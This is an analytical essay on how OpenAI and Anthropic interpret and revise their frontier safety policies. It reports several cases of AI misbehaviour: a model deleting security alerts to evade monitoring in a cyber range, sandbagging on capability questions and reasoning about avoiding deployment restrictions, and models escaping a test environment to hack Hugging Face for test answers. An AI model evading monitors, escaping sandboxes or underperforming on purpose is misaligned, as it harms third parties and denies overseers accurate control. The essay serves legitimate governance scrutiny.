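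That claim is clearly useful if High cyber ability alone triggers the requirement, because OpenAI can then meet the requirement by showing that the model lacks autonomy. On OpenAI's reading, the claim has almost no use, because the requirement would apply only to models with long-range autonomy, and OpenAI couldn't make the claim about those models. OpenAI does say that the appendix is illustrative, and the drafting may have been careless. Still, the better reading is one that gives the first item on the list a purpose.

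In practice the two readings differ most when nobody knows how autonomous a model is:

| What the evidence shows | If High cyber ability is enough | If the model must also have long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks long-range autonomy | The requirement applies, and the evidence satisfies it | The requirement does not apply |
| Nobody can tell | The requirement applies, and OpenAI must satisfy it in another way | Unclear, because the framework has no rule for doubtful cases |
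| The model has long-range autonomy | The requirement applies, and OpenAI must satisfy it in another way | The same |

The other ways include showing that the model reliably follows human values or instructions, that oversight catches harmful actions before they succeed, or that the model can't access the systems it would need to cause harm. The critics read the policy as requiring proof before OpenAI used GPT-5.3-Codex widely, while OpenAI read it as allowing wide use unless it found evidence of autonomy.

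OpenAI had other possible defences that it didn't use in the card. It could have argued that its internal use was too small to count as "large-scale", but it monitored "all internal Codex usage" through standard tools, which doesn't suggest a small trial. It could also have argued that a model it only *treats* as High, as a precaution, has not really reached High. But it wrote that this treatment activated "the associated safeguards", so it had accepted the consequences of the label.

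### A reading from before the dispute

People who read the framework in February 2026 already knew which interpretation suited OpenAI, but Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the blog AI Lab Watch, read it in April 2025, before there was a model to argue about. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, he wrote that High cyber capability triggers security controls, misuse safeguards for external deployment, and misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. He added that cyber was the only category that triggers misalignment safeguards.

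That is the critics' reading, but Stein-Perlman added "probably" to the entry and said in a footnote that the safeguards might apply only if the model also had long-range autonomy. "It's not clear", he wrote. In another footnote, he traced the same connection through the research table and the appendix and called the result confusing.

Stein-Perlman described OpenAI in the same post as "very untrustworthy on AI safety", so he had no wish to excuse it, and his doubts are good evidence that the passage really was ambiguous. They also count against Calvin, and against the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that the passage was unambiguous and that OpenAI had violated it. Still, when Stein-Perlman had to choose, he chose cyber capability as the trigger, so OpenAI's reading was one a careful reader could find in the text but not the one he favored.

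It is also a little surprising that OpenAI had only "recently realized" there was a problem, since he had pointed it out in a public post ten months earlier. OpenAI's drafters may never have read the post, though.

### Did the model lack long-range autonomy?

Even if OpenAI was right about the text, it still needed to know whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, and it had no good way to find out. It wrote in the card that it did not have "robust evaluations and thresholding" for this ability, meaning it lacked both a reliable test and a score at which it would conclude that a model had the ability. It had been working on the problem since at least April 2025, when it said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it was developing evaluations for its research categories, including long-range autonomy.

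In the meantime, OpenAI relied on proxies, which are tests of related abilities. The only one it named in the card was TerminalBench, which gives a model tasks to complete through a computer's command line. According to the launch results that Mowshowitz collected, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3%, against 64% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 65.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A high score doesn't prove long-range autonomy, because a model can be good at many short tasks and bad at one long one, but it is odd support for a claim that the model lacked that ability. OpenAI didn't say what score would have changed its mind.

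The best evidence for OpenAI came from Irregular, an outside security lab. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the tests in Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which require a model to plan a cyber operation with many stages, choose between branches, and recover when something goes wrong. In Irregular's other tests, the model sometimes stopped without solving the problem, often because it asked for hints or gave up, although its instructions forbade this. The testers then had to restart it. A model that testers have to restart doesn't seem capable of running a secret campaign inside OpenAI.

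Other results in the same card suggest the opposite. OpenAI's cyber range is a set of simulated computer networks in which a model must plan and complete a whole attack. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at least once in 12 of the 15 scenarios (80%), compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. One scenario required controlling a machine over an unreliable connection, which involved much guessing and waiting, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI had seen do this reliably. OpenAI concluded that the model's progress across the scenarios suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", yet elsewhere in the card it says it has no evidence for a similar ability.

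In another scenario, the model was supposed to break into a machine without setting off too many alarms, but it set off too many. It then searched the machine, found a key that someone had left in a log file, used the key to enter the system that collected the alarms, deleted them, and finished the job. OpenAI had not intended this route to exist. After staff closed it, the model kept trying similar things without success. The episode shows some of the skill at getting past monitoring services that the cyber row warns about. It is not evidence that the model would turn on its developer, because OpenAI had told it to carry out the simulated attack.

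The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, also tested GPT-5.3-Codex and found that it kept making progress on hard cyber problems after 50 million or more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and tens of hours of analysis. The model could work for so long because of compaction, a technique that lets it continue after its working memory fills up. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* had already described an earlier model as "coherently working over millions of tokens in a single task". Working through 50 million tokens shows impressive endurance, but the definition of long-range autonomy also requires that no human directs the work. OpenAI did not say how much the government's testers, who included cybersecurity experts, steered the model.

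Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave another reason for caution. It scored GPT-5.3-Codex at 0.88 out of 1 on tests of its ability to sabotage AI research, up from 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and noted that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rely mainly on a model's inability to do harm. OpenAI's argument about autonomy relies on this. Apollo's sabotage tests were short and told the model to do damage, so they don't measure long-range autonomy directly. But Apollo also found that the model sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about its abilities, and in some cases reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. This makes the model's failures weaker evidence that it can't do something.

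These results don't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy as OpenAI defines it, and the zero on CyScenarioBench is hard to reconcile with a model that could run a serious cyberattack from start to finish. But the results don't rule out such autonomy, and OpenAI handled the doubt differently in two parts of the same card. It applied the High rules for cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached High, although it had no "definitive evidence" of this. For autonomy, it had no robust test and treated the lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the rules.

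Mowshowitz praised the first decision but objected to the second, arguing that if OpenAI can't rule the ability out, it should act as though the model has it. He went slightly too far in saying that OpenAI admitted it could not rule the ability out, because OpenAI admitted only that it lacked robust evaluations. The framework also has no rule for inconclusive tests. Even so, OpenAI gave no reason for being cautious about one ability and relaxed about the other, and caution about autonomy would have been much more awkward for it.

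It would have been awkward because OpenAI did not have the safeguards ready. It had been monitoring its internal use of models for five months, but asynchronously, reviewing actions after the model had taken them. OpenAI wrote that this did not prevent harm in a way that "would be adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". It believed the monitoring showed a low tendency to misbehave, which might have helped with one of the other claims in the appendix. However, it did not publish a case on that basis that the model met the misalignment standard.

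OpenAI was unusually open about this, and most of the evidence against its determination comes from its own system card. Calvin still saw some irony in the company's position, because one of its researchers, Noam Brown, had criticised Anthropic for improvising when it cleared Claude Opus 4.6, which was released on the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex. Calvin called the criticism valid, and asked why it didn't apply "with at least equal force" to OpenAI's finding on autonomy.

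### What happened by December 2026

By early December, there was no public sign that California had taken action against OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. State attorneys general did tell OpenAI on 4 August, in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), that it may have violated state and federal law. But their letter was about a separate incident in July, when OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

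OpenAI had not published its promised clarification of the framework by then either, so the disputed row was unchanged. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) said that the company "will evolve" the framework to bring together its safeguards for training and deployment, but did not mention the autonomy condition.

Since May 2026, the company's official framework under the California law has been a separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. It omits both the condition that High cyber ability must occur "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy and the requirement that the condition was supposed to limit. OpenAI says only that it tailors its safety measures to a model's capability and deployment "as appropriate", and that the document covers internal use "in some cases". The document includes a scale for the risk of losing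 control of a model, which combines autonomy with the ability to deceive, but OpenAI describes most of that scale as "exploratory". The new document mostly doesn't address whether OpenAI interpreted the old one correctly, so it neither confirms that interpretation nor gives critics a specific sentence to cite.

The Hugging Face incident revived the argument in a new form. OpenAI said the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and a more capable unreleased model. While taking a cybersecurity test, they broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers. KQED reported that Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Fifteen months earlier, the harms column had described much the same danger, a model escaping its sandbox.

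OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity. If its models could now also work for days without direction, even OpenAI's reading of its policy required the misalignment safeguards. Johnston made this point in a later Fortune article, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models…* (Nolan, 2026). He argued that OpenAI had said in February that its model lacked long-range autonomy, but the model that hacked Hugging Face clearly had it, "so where are the safeguards now?" OpenAI told Nolan that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

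In August OpenAI described much stronger protections. It had expanded its monitoring to all training and testing in which models at least as capable as Sol used tools, and aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff are expected to stop the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. It had also paused one kind of training for two weeks.

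OpenAI badly needed the safeguards only about five months after it thought they were unnecessary. This doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February, since the July models were newer and more capable. But a rule that applied at High cyber ability, without waiting for a finding on autonomy, would have given the company those five months to prepare.

### Verdict

OpenAI's reading of its policy is possible but not the best one. The wording is ambiguous, as Stein-Perlman's footnotes show, and OpenAI may well be telling the truth about what it meant. But the safeguards entry has its own conditions, which don't include autonomy, and the appendix treats a lack of autonomy as a way to meet the requirement. OpenAI has published no drafts or notes from 2025 that would show a different intention. Even if the two readings were equally good, the stricter one should prevail, because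 OpenAI wrote the sentence and benefited from the looser meaning. On the stricter reading, OpenAI did not show that it had met its policy when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI's factual premise, that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, is weaker than its reading of the policy. Irregular's results make the premise fairly plausible, but OpenAI had no robust test and no threshold, and several results suggested the ability was growing. OpenAI could fairly say that it had not found long-range autonomy. But it needed either to show that the model lacked this ability or to treat the doubt as it had treated the doubt about cybersecurity, and it did neither.

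## Does the reading match what earlier versions said?

When OpenAI and its critics argued about GPT-5.3-Codex, the policy text had not changed. When a developer rewrites its policy, outsiders can check the developer's account of its past against the older text.

Suppose Larch's policy used to cover closed trials and no longer does. If Larch says it changed its mind, it concedes that the old policy covered them, and the argument is then about whether it had good reasons for the change. Larch might instead say it never meant to cover them, which is a claim about the past that the old text may contradict.

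Anthropic's promise to pause is a good test because the company published nine versions of its policy in under three years. It made the promise in September 2023 and dropped it in February 2026. Anthropic called this a change, but the employee who led the rewrite also suggested that the promise had been conditional all along.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In version 1.0, Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's rules for handling dangerous germs. ASL-2 was for the Claude models that existed at the time. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help.

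Anthropic wrote that following this scheme "implies that we commit to pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety procedures. By scaling, it meant making models more capable, whether with more computing power or better methods.

The pause had a definite trigger. Anthropic would test a model every three months and each time its effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold. It would set the trigger below the danger level, aiming for a sixfold margin in effective compute. A model that just missed the trigger in one round of tests would therefore have at most four times as much effective compute by the next, still short of the danger level.

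If a model triggered a test before the next level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If the test turned out to be too cautious, Anthropic could resume, but only after writing new tests and amending the policy. If the model really was close to the next level, Anthropic would not resume training until it had defined that level and put its security measures in place. If the model was already past it, staff would lock down the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and consider deleting them.

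Anthropic's one exception was an "extreme emergency", in which it could imagine "a substantial loosening of these restrictions". Its example was a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to stop it. Even then, Anthropic would consult governments and make its case in public as far as it could.

Anthropic treated ordinary competition differently. In a footnote on how to measure a model's danger, it wrote that a model might need weaker safeguards if dangerous information became easier to find elsewhere. But it refused to count information from rival language models, because counting it could start a "race to the bottom". It added that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

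Anthropic also reserved the right to amend the policy, with its board's approval and after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It expected most updates to be "incremental", such as adding a safety level or slightly modifying the tests.

### The footnote of 2024

Version 2.0, from October 2024, still opened by describing Anthropic's policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. But it made a pause easier to avoid. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If those failed, it would withdraw the model or delete the weights. It would also pause training of any equally capable model until ASL-3 security was in place, though safeguards against misuse could come later.

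The larger change was in footnote 18. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered the safeguards, it would also acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

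Under version 2.0, a careless company could give Anthropic reason to loosen its safeguards, which had previously taken something like a rogue state. Anthropic attached a changelog that describes "the most notable changes" over nearly two pages but leaves this one out. Anthropic wrote there that it was "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, so someone who read only the changelog would have thought the promise was as firm as before.

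### What replaced the promise

In version 3.0, released in February 2026, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The strictest requirements became recommendations, which the company said it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. It explained that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

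An appendix about competitors still contains a promise to delay. The promise applies to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close to one | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
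| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To delay as needed until it reduces risk at least as much as they do |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Several developers are close together and at least one is careless (not in the appendix) | No promise to delay |

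The last row describes the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for. Anthropic used to promise to pause unless a rival's conduct justified an exception, and now it promises to pause only if its rivals are far behind or behaving well. GovAI calls this a change of baseline, from strong safeguards that Anthropic might lower to weaker ones that it might raise.

Anthropic does not promise to delay if a model is below the threshold for automating AI research. For example, if a model could help experts design a new biological weapon, Anthropic promises to cover more kinds of use with protections at least as strong as its existing ones. GovAI finds it unclear whether the company would pause if it failed to keep that promise.

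Anthropic published four more versions by July 2026. In version 3.1, it added that it remained free to pause in other situations and "would strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic wrote on its policy page that this "was true of RSP v3", which is correct, since nothing in version 3.0 stopped the company from pausing. The addition clarifies that freedom but doesn't restore the old duty. Versions 3.2 and 3.3 mainly dealt with external review and biological weapons, and the three commitments about competitors remained in version 3.4.

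But version 3.4 changed when the first two of them apply, because it changed what "highly capable" means. A model can cross the threshold either by being able to replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost or by contributing to a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. In version 3.1, Anthropic defined this acceleration as double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. In version 3.4, progress must also be double the fastest sustained rate the company has observed without such help.

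Suppose that unaided researchers once increased effective compute ninefold a year but would now manage only threefold, and that AI tools keep the rate at ninefold. Unaided researchers would now need two years to achieve ninefold growth, so AI has doubled the rate of progress and the version 3.1 comparison is met. Version 3.4 would require 81-fold growth in one year, equivalent to two years at the earlier ninefold rate. Anthropic explained in its changelog that it would not count such a case, because steady progress may not speed up later. That is a sensible account of the threshold's purpose, but the change also postpones the point at which Anthropic's promises to delay take effect, and Anthropic doesn't mention this in the changelog.

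### Was the promise always conditional?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, published a personal defence of it the same day, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic had "always had the ability to revise" its policy. He added that the policy had always contained language "specifically flagging" that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. He granted that it had been easy to think Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did to resist the Sirens, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

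Karnofsky is right that Anthropic could always revise the policy, because version 1.0 included a procedure for doing so, but wrong that it had always flagged this reason. For the first thirteen months, the policy had only the emergency exception and a footnote rejecting a similar excuse. That exception was also about someone else's conduct, but a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe is very different from a company that hasn't adopted similar commitments. GovAI found that the exception was narrow in the first version and broader in the second.

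Anthropic didn't use the broader exception in 2026 either. Karnofsky considered whether the company should have waited until it needed the exception, but leaned against waiting. He feared other developers would learn they could scrap their commitments as soon as these became inconvenient. So Anthropic relied on its general power to amend the policy, which would have let it drop the promise even if footnote 18 had never existed.

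Karnofsky also calls the old promise "implied unilateral commitments". "Implied" is too weak, since the 2023 text contains the words "we commit to pause". Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. It described the policy as protocols "that we are unilaterally adopting", and mentioned neither the emergency exception nor any condition about rivals. "Unilaterally" may only mean that Anthropic wasn't waiting for others to start. But the statement also urged every frontier developer to adopt such a policy, so it would have been a natural place to say that Anthropic's promise depended on their doing so.

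Karnofsky's record is more consistent than the company's. METR published its first post about such policies a week after version 1.0, and he says the post captures what he and METR were trying to do. In it, METR suggested that developers include an escape clause for cases where rivals' scaling posed unacceptable risks and nothing else had worked. A developer using the clause would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

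Critics pointed to Karnofsky's 2024 report *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, which describes commitments under which a developer would delay a model "if needed" to get safeguards ready. Karnofsky replied that the report also recommends escape clauses, in case a less careful developer comes close to building more capable models. He is right about the report. But if he and METR had to advise developers to write such a clause into their policies, the clause wasn't there by default. People who read a policy without one could fairly take the promise as firm.

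Karnofsky's account is also limited as evidence of what Anthropic intended in 2023. He began advising the company on its policy about a year after it adopted version 1.0, and joined full-time in January 2025. He writes that his views are his own, so his account would not meet the *Kisor* requirement that a reading be an official position.

Anthropic's official account is different: in the introduction to version 3.0, it wrote that the previous policy had committed it to keep the risks from its own models acceptably low, whatever its rivals did. That fits the 2023 text well but overlooks footnote 18, so it makes the old promise sound slightly firmer than it had become. An outsider can accept this as an honest admission that the company changed its mind, because a company trying to hide its retreat from a promise would hardly exaggerate that promise.

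Some critics said Anthropic employees had privately described the policy to them as a binding commitment, and that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics. Outsiders can't check private conversations, but the published text and the statement to the British government are enough to explain why people believed the promise was firm.

GovAI's researchers thought that Anthropic had failed to correct the impression that its commitment was binding. They also thought that dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because the company would no longer face the reputational damage of breaking a public promise. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they concluded that being honest about constraints was better than keeping a commitment the company wouldn't follow.

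Others were less forgiving. One critic told Karnofsky that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned, but not to remove the promise to pause altogether. Anthropic wrote in the 2023 text that most updates would be incremental, which supports this. Another critic argued that a company hasn't really committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. The dropped promise is fair evidence of how far people can rely on the company's commitments, but it doesn't show that Anthropic misrepresented what the old policy meant.

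### The promise to define ASL-4

The pause also depended on another promise in version 1.0. Anthropic hadn't defined ASL-4, the level after ASL-3, because it thought such an early definition would soon be out of date, but it committed to define it "by the time we reach ASL-3". Before training past the point where a model triggered the ASL-3 tests, it would describe ASL-4 abilities and write tests for their warning signs. Otherwise, Anthropic could have trained a model past the next danger level without noticing.

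A year later, Anthropic wrote in version 2.0 that it was "currently working on" the thresholds for ASL-4 safeguards. It promised to assess any model that crossed the ASL-3 thresholds against these "forthcoming" thresholds before releasing it. The deadline for setting the ASL-4 thresholds had therefore moved from the training of such a model to its release.

Anthropic ended the promise in version 2.1, in March 2025. It explained in the changelog that keeping it "would add unnecessary complexity", because capability thresholds don't naturally fall into discrete levels. Instead, it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, as it did in May 2025 when it activated ASL-3 protections.

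Anthropic delivered part of what it had promised. In version 2.1, it set out thresholds that would require more than ASL-3 safeguards, including one for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons. But as GovAI points out, it never clearly defined the ASL-4 safeguards.

Anthropic is frank about the broken-off promise in the changelog, but not in its shorter accounts. It summarised version 2.1 on its policy page as "minor updates" and mentioned the new commitment to reconsider the list, but not the commitment it replaced. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that it had "intentionally left the later ASLs" largely undefined and had "hoped to develop them in more detail" later. Anthropic did leave them undefined on purpose in 2023, but it had also committed to a deadline for ASL-4, and "hoped" makes that commitment sound like an aspiration.

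### How OpenAI changed its policy

OpenAI made comparable changes between its 2023 and 2025 frameworks. The 2023 version treated persuasion, a model's ability to change people's beliefs, as one of four main risk categories. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would address that risk through other rules, such as its restrictions on political campaigning.

OpenAI also allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This resembles Anthropic's footnote 18, but OpenAI described it in the public announcement of its new framework.

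Neither change is inconsistent in the relevant sense, because OpenAI presented both as changes. It would be inconsistent if OpenAI later claimed that persuasion had never been among the severe risks in its framework, because the public 2023 version includes it.

### How to compare two versions

A changelog includes only the changes a developer chose to mention, so it is a useful starting point but not enough on its own. Anthropic's entry for version 3.0, its largest revision, is two sentences long and links to the announcement. The company's policy page has marked-up comparisons with the previous text for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0. Anyone who wants to know exactly what that rewrite removed has to compare it with version 2.2 themselves.

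The most reliable method is to list every promise the developer made in the older version and look for its counterpart in the newer one. Each promise will be intact, reworded, reduced to a goal or recommendation, or missing. In 2023, for example, Anthropic promised to manage its "plans and finances" so that it could support a pause in training. In version 2.0, it promised to develop procedures for pausing and to tell "internal stakeholders" that a pause was possible, but it no longer mentioned money. Searching for "pause" would find both passages and could suggest that little had changed, and the changelog doesn't mention the difference.

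The comparison has to include footnotes and definitions. Footnote 18 weakened the main promise of version 2.0, and the new definition in version 3.4 narrowed two promises, all without changing the wording of the promises themselves. Searching the whole document for any redefined term shows which other rules use it.

The last step is to collect what the developer has said about the change and sort it into admissions and claims of continuity. If the developer admits the change, as Anthropic did when it remarked that the old policy took no account of rivals, outsiders should judge the new rule on its merits. A claim of continuity, such as Karnofsky's "always", is true only if every earlier version supports it. A false claim may be an honest mistake. Karnofsky had worked mostly with the later versions and may have remembered their wording as older than it was.

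Developers are sometimes right that a change only clarifies the earlier text, as when Anthropic added that it was free to pause. An outsider can check this by looking for an action that the old text required or forbade and the new text treats differently. There is none in this case, because Anthropic was free to pause or not under both versions.

### When learning justifies a revision

Karnofsky's best defence of version 3.0 is that rules written early for a fast-moving technology will often turn out to be wrong, and rigid promises can then force a company to do things that aren't good for safety. This argument doesn't depend on what the old policy meant. He wants people to judge revisions on their merits, without presuming that a loosened promise is bad. He says he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first policy if he had expected people to treat it as sacred.

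If outsiders treat every loosening of a policy as a betrayal, developers will learn to promise very little. But a promise is useful to outsiders mainly because it is supposed to hold when it becomes inconvenient, and that is also when a developer can easily say "we have learned" to justify a change. This defence is convincing when the developer can name something it found out after writing the old rule, and when that discovery explains the particular change it made.

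Anthropic's change to its testing schedule meets this standard. In version 2.0, it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six because it had found that the shorter interval made teams test often instead of thoroughly. Nobody could have been sure of that before trying it, and a longer interval addresses the problem.

The case for dropping the pause is more mixed. Anthropic did learn some relevant things from running the policy. It had expected capability thresholds to give clear warnings that would persuade governments to act, but the tests proved ambiguous. Once its models could pass most of the quick biological tests, Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished.

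Karnofsky also describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models were below the higher thresholds, since crossing one could have forced the company to pause. He saw no plausible way to protect models against state-backed attackers in the time available without pausing AI development, potentially for years. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result of the pressure, but a rule that gives a company such a strong reason to underrate its own models is flawed.

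However, Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition, which it knew about in 2023. It had warned of a race to the bottom in a footnote, and a week later METR discussed what to do about less careful rivals. Karnofsky writes that even the poor prospects for regulation were "not a very recent update". On this point, Anthropic mostly gave more weight to a problem it had already seen. A company can honestly do that, but people who relied on its earlier judgment have a fair complaint.

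The explanation for ending the ASL-4 promise is also only partly successful. If thresholds don't fall into neat levels, Anthropic had a good reason to stop promising to define the next level. But that doesn't explain why it left the safeguards for its higher thresholds so vague, because it could have specified them for each threshold separately.

A developer can't defend a claim that its policy's meaning never changed by saying it has learned more, because if it had always held its present view, it had nothing to learn. Learning more also doesn't excuse a breach of the old text while that text was in force.

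Even a well-justified revision affects how much outsiders should rely on the next promise. Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise before its models reached the levels at which it expected the promise to be hardest to keep. The change took a year after Karnofsky began pushing for it in February 2025. The commitments to delay in version 3.4 are therefore decent evidence of what Anthropic would do in the next few months if the conditions for delay were met, but much weaker evidence of what it would do in two years.

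## Does it matter when the reading appears relative to a release?

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security rules for its next generation of models. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied those rules to. Anthropic had published and explained the change, so anyone could compare the two versions, and critics objected mainly to the timing.

A reading published before the developer needs it is better evidence of good faith than one published when a model is ready for release. By then, the developer knows which words in its policy could block or delay the release, and every week of delay costs it money. A year earlier, it could only have guessed which reading would suit it. But developers now release models so often that almost any date is close to a release.

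### How often it happens by chance

If a developer releases a model every 30 days and revises its policy on a random date, the revision has an 8 in 30 chance, or about 27%, of falling within the eight days before a release. It would then look as badly timed as Anthropic's, even though the release had no influence on its date.

If 80% of self-serving revisions come in those eight days, compared with 27% of good-faith ones, an outsider who starts 50% confident of good faith should drop to 25%. But the timing of good-faith revisions is not really random. Staff apply the policy to a new model line by line shortly before its release, when they are most likely to notice unclear definitions. If 60% of good-faith revisions come in the same eight days, the outsider should drop only to 43%.

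Anthropic has revised its policy often enough for a rough check:

| Version | Date | Next new Claude model | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 22 October 2024 | 7 |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 52 |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 8 |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | 42 |
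| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | 5 |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May 2026 | 29 |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May 2026 | 2 |

Four of the seven revisions came no more than eight days before a release. Anthropic announced new models on twelve dates in this period, or about one every seven weeks, so only about 16% of days were that close to the next release. If the revision dates were random, four or more of the seven would be this close less than 2% of the time. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests, because the eight-day window comes from the revision that critics complained about, and seven is a small sample. Still, Anthropic probably tends to revise its policy just before a release.

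This pattern could mean that Anthropic is fitting its rules to its models, or that it is fixing problems it finds while applying them. The second explanation is plausible because, under version 2.2, Anthropic aimed to clarify any unintentionally ambiguous passage in the next update.

A better test is whether the release would have violated the old rule. Suppose Larch's policy requires two outside laboratories to test every model, and Larch reduces this to one three days before a launch. If two laboratories had already tested the model, Larch didn't need the change for this launch, and the timing is probably a coincidence. If only one had, the launch depended on the change, and Larch should explain why it decided that week that the rule was flawed.

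A developer that fails this test benefited immediately from changing the rule, so outsiders should demand better reasons for the change. Failing doesn't prove bad faith, because the old rule may have been a poor one.

### Anthropic's insider footnote

By 2025, Anthropic used the name ASL-3 for two sets of safeguards, one against misuse of a model and one against theft of its weights. The security standard lists the attackers Anthropic must protect the weights from, including criminal hackers, corporate spies and its own employees. Anthropic changed a footnote that limits what it must do about employees.

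In version 2.1, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk". It excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled engineer secretly working for a foreign intelligence service. In version 2.2, it promised controls against "basic insider risk" and excluded all "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders".

The new footnote also defines these terms by access, not skill. A basic insider has no access to "systems that process model weights", while a sophisticated insider has permanent access or can request temporary access. An engineer who knows nothing about espionage therefore counts as sophisticated if she can request temporary access. Anthropic did not explain which systems it meant or how many employees could request access.

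Anthropic called this "a minor revision" on its policy page and gave its reasons in the changelog. ASL-3 security was meant for models that could help novices make biological or similar weapons, or that could do the work of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic reasoned that the danger with weapons comes from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably gets past those safeguards) than through theft. It added that relatively few employees could steal the weights. For AI research, it saw the main danger as the model itself sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

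The argument about weapons is reasonable but incomplete. One employee who stole the weights and put them online would also give many people an unprotected model. Critics added that thieves might want the model for another reason, such as its commercial value, and that it could then spread widely. They also argued that a model able to replace junior AI researchers would be very useful to a careless or hostile developer that stole it.

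The critics also thought the change might weaken protection against outsiders. Criminal groups are still on Anthropic's list of attackers to guard against, and they often get in by taking over an employee's account. If Anthropic no longer has to guard against employees with access, it may also protect less well against someone using their accounts. The two problems differ, though, because a physical security key can stop a hacker who has stolen a password but not an employee who decides to steal the weights.

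### Would Opus 4 have broken the old footnote?

In its announcement, Anthropic described its use of ASL-3 for Opus 4 as a precaution. It said it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed these protections and had "proactively decided" to apply them. But both versions of the policy required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. Its uncertainty about Opus 4 therefore made ASL-3 mandatory.

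This matters because the security standard covered stored models as well as released ones. If Anthropic concluded before 14 May that it couldn't rule out the threshold, the old footnote applied to Opus 4 from the day of that conclusion until the revision. The announcement doesn't give the date of the conclusion. If it came after 14 May, the company had at most eight days to finish the process before launch, so an earlier date seems more likely.

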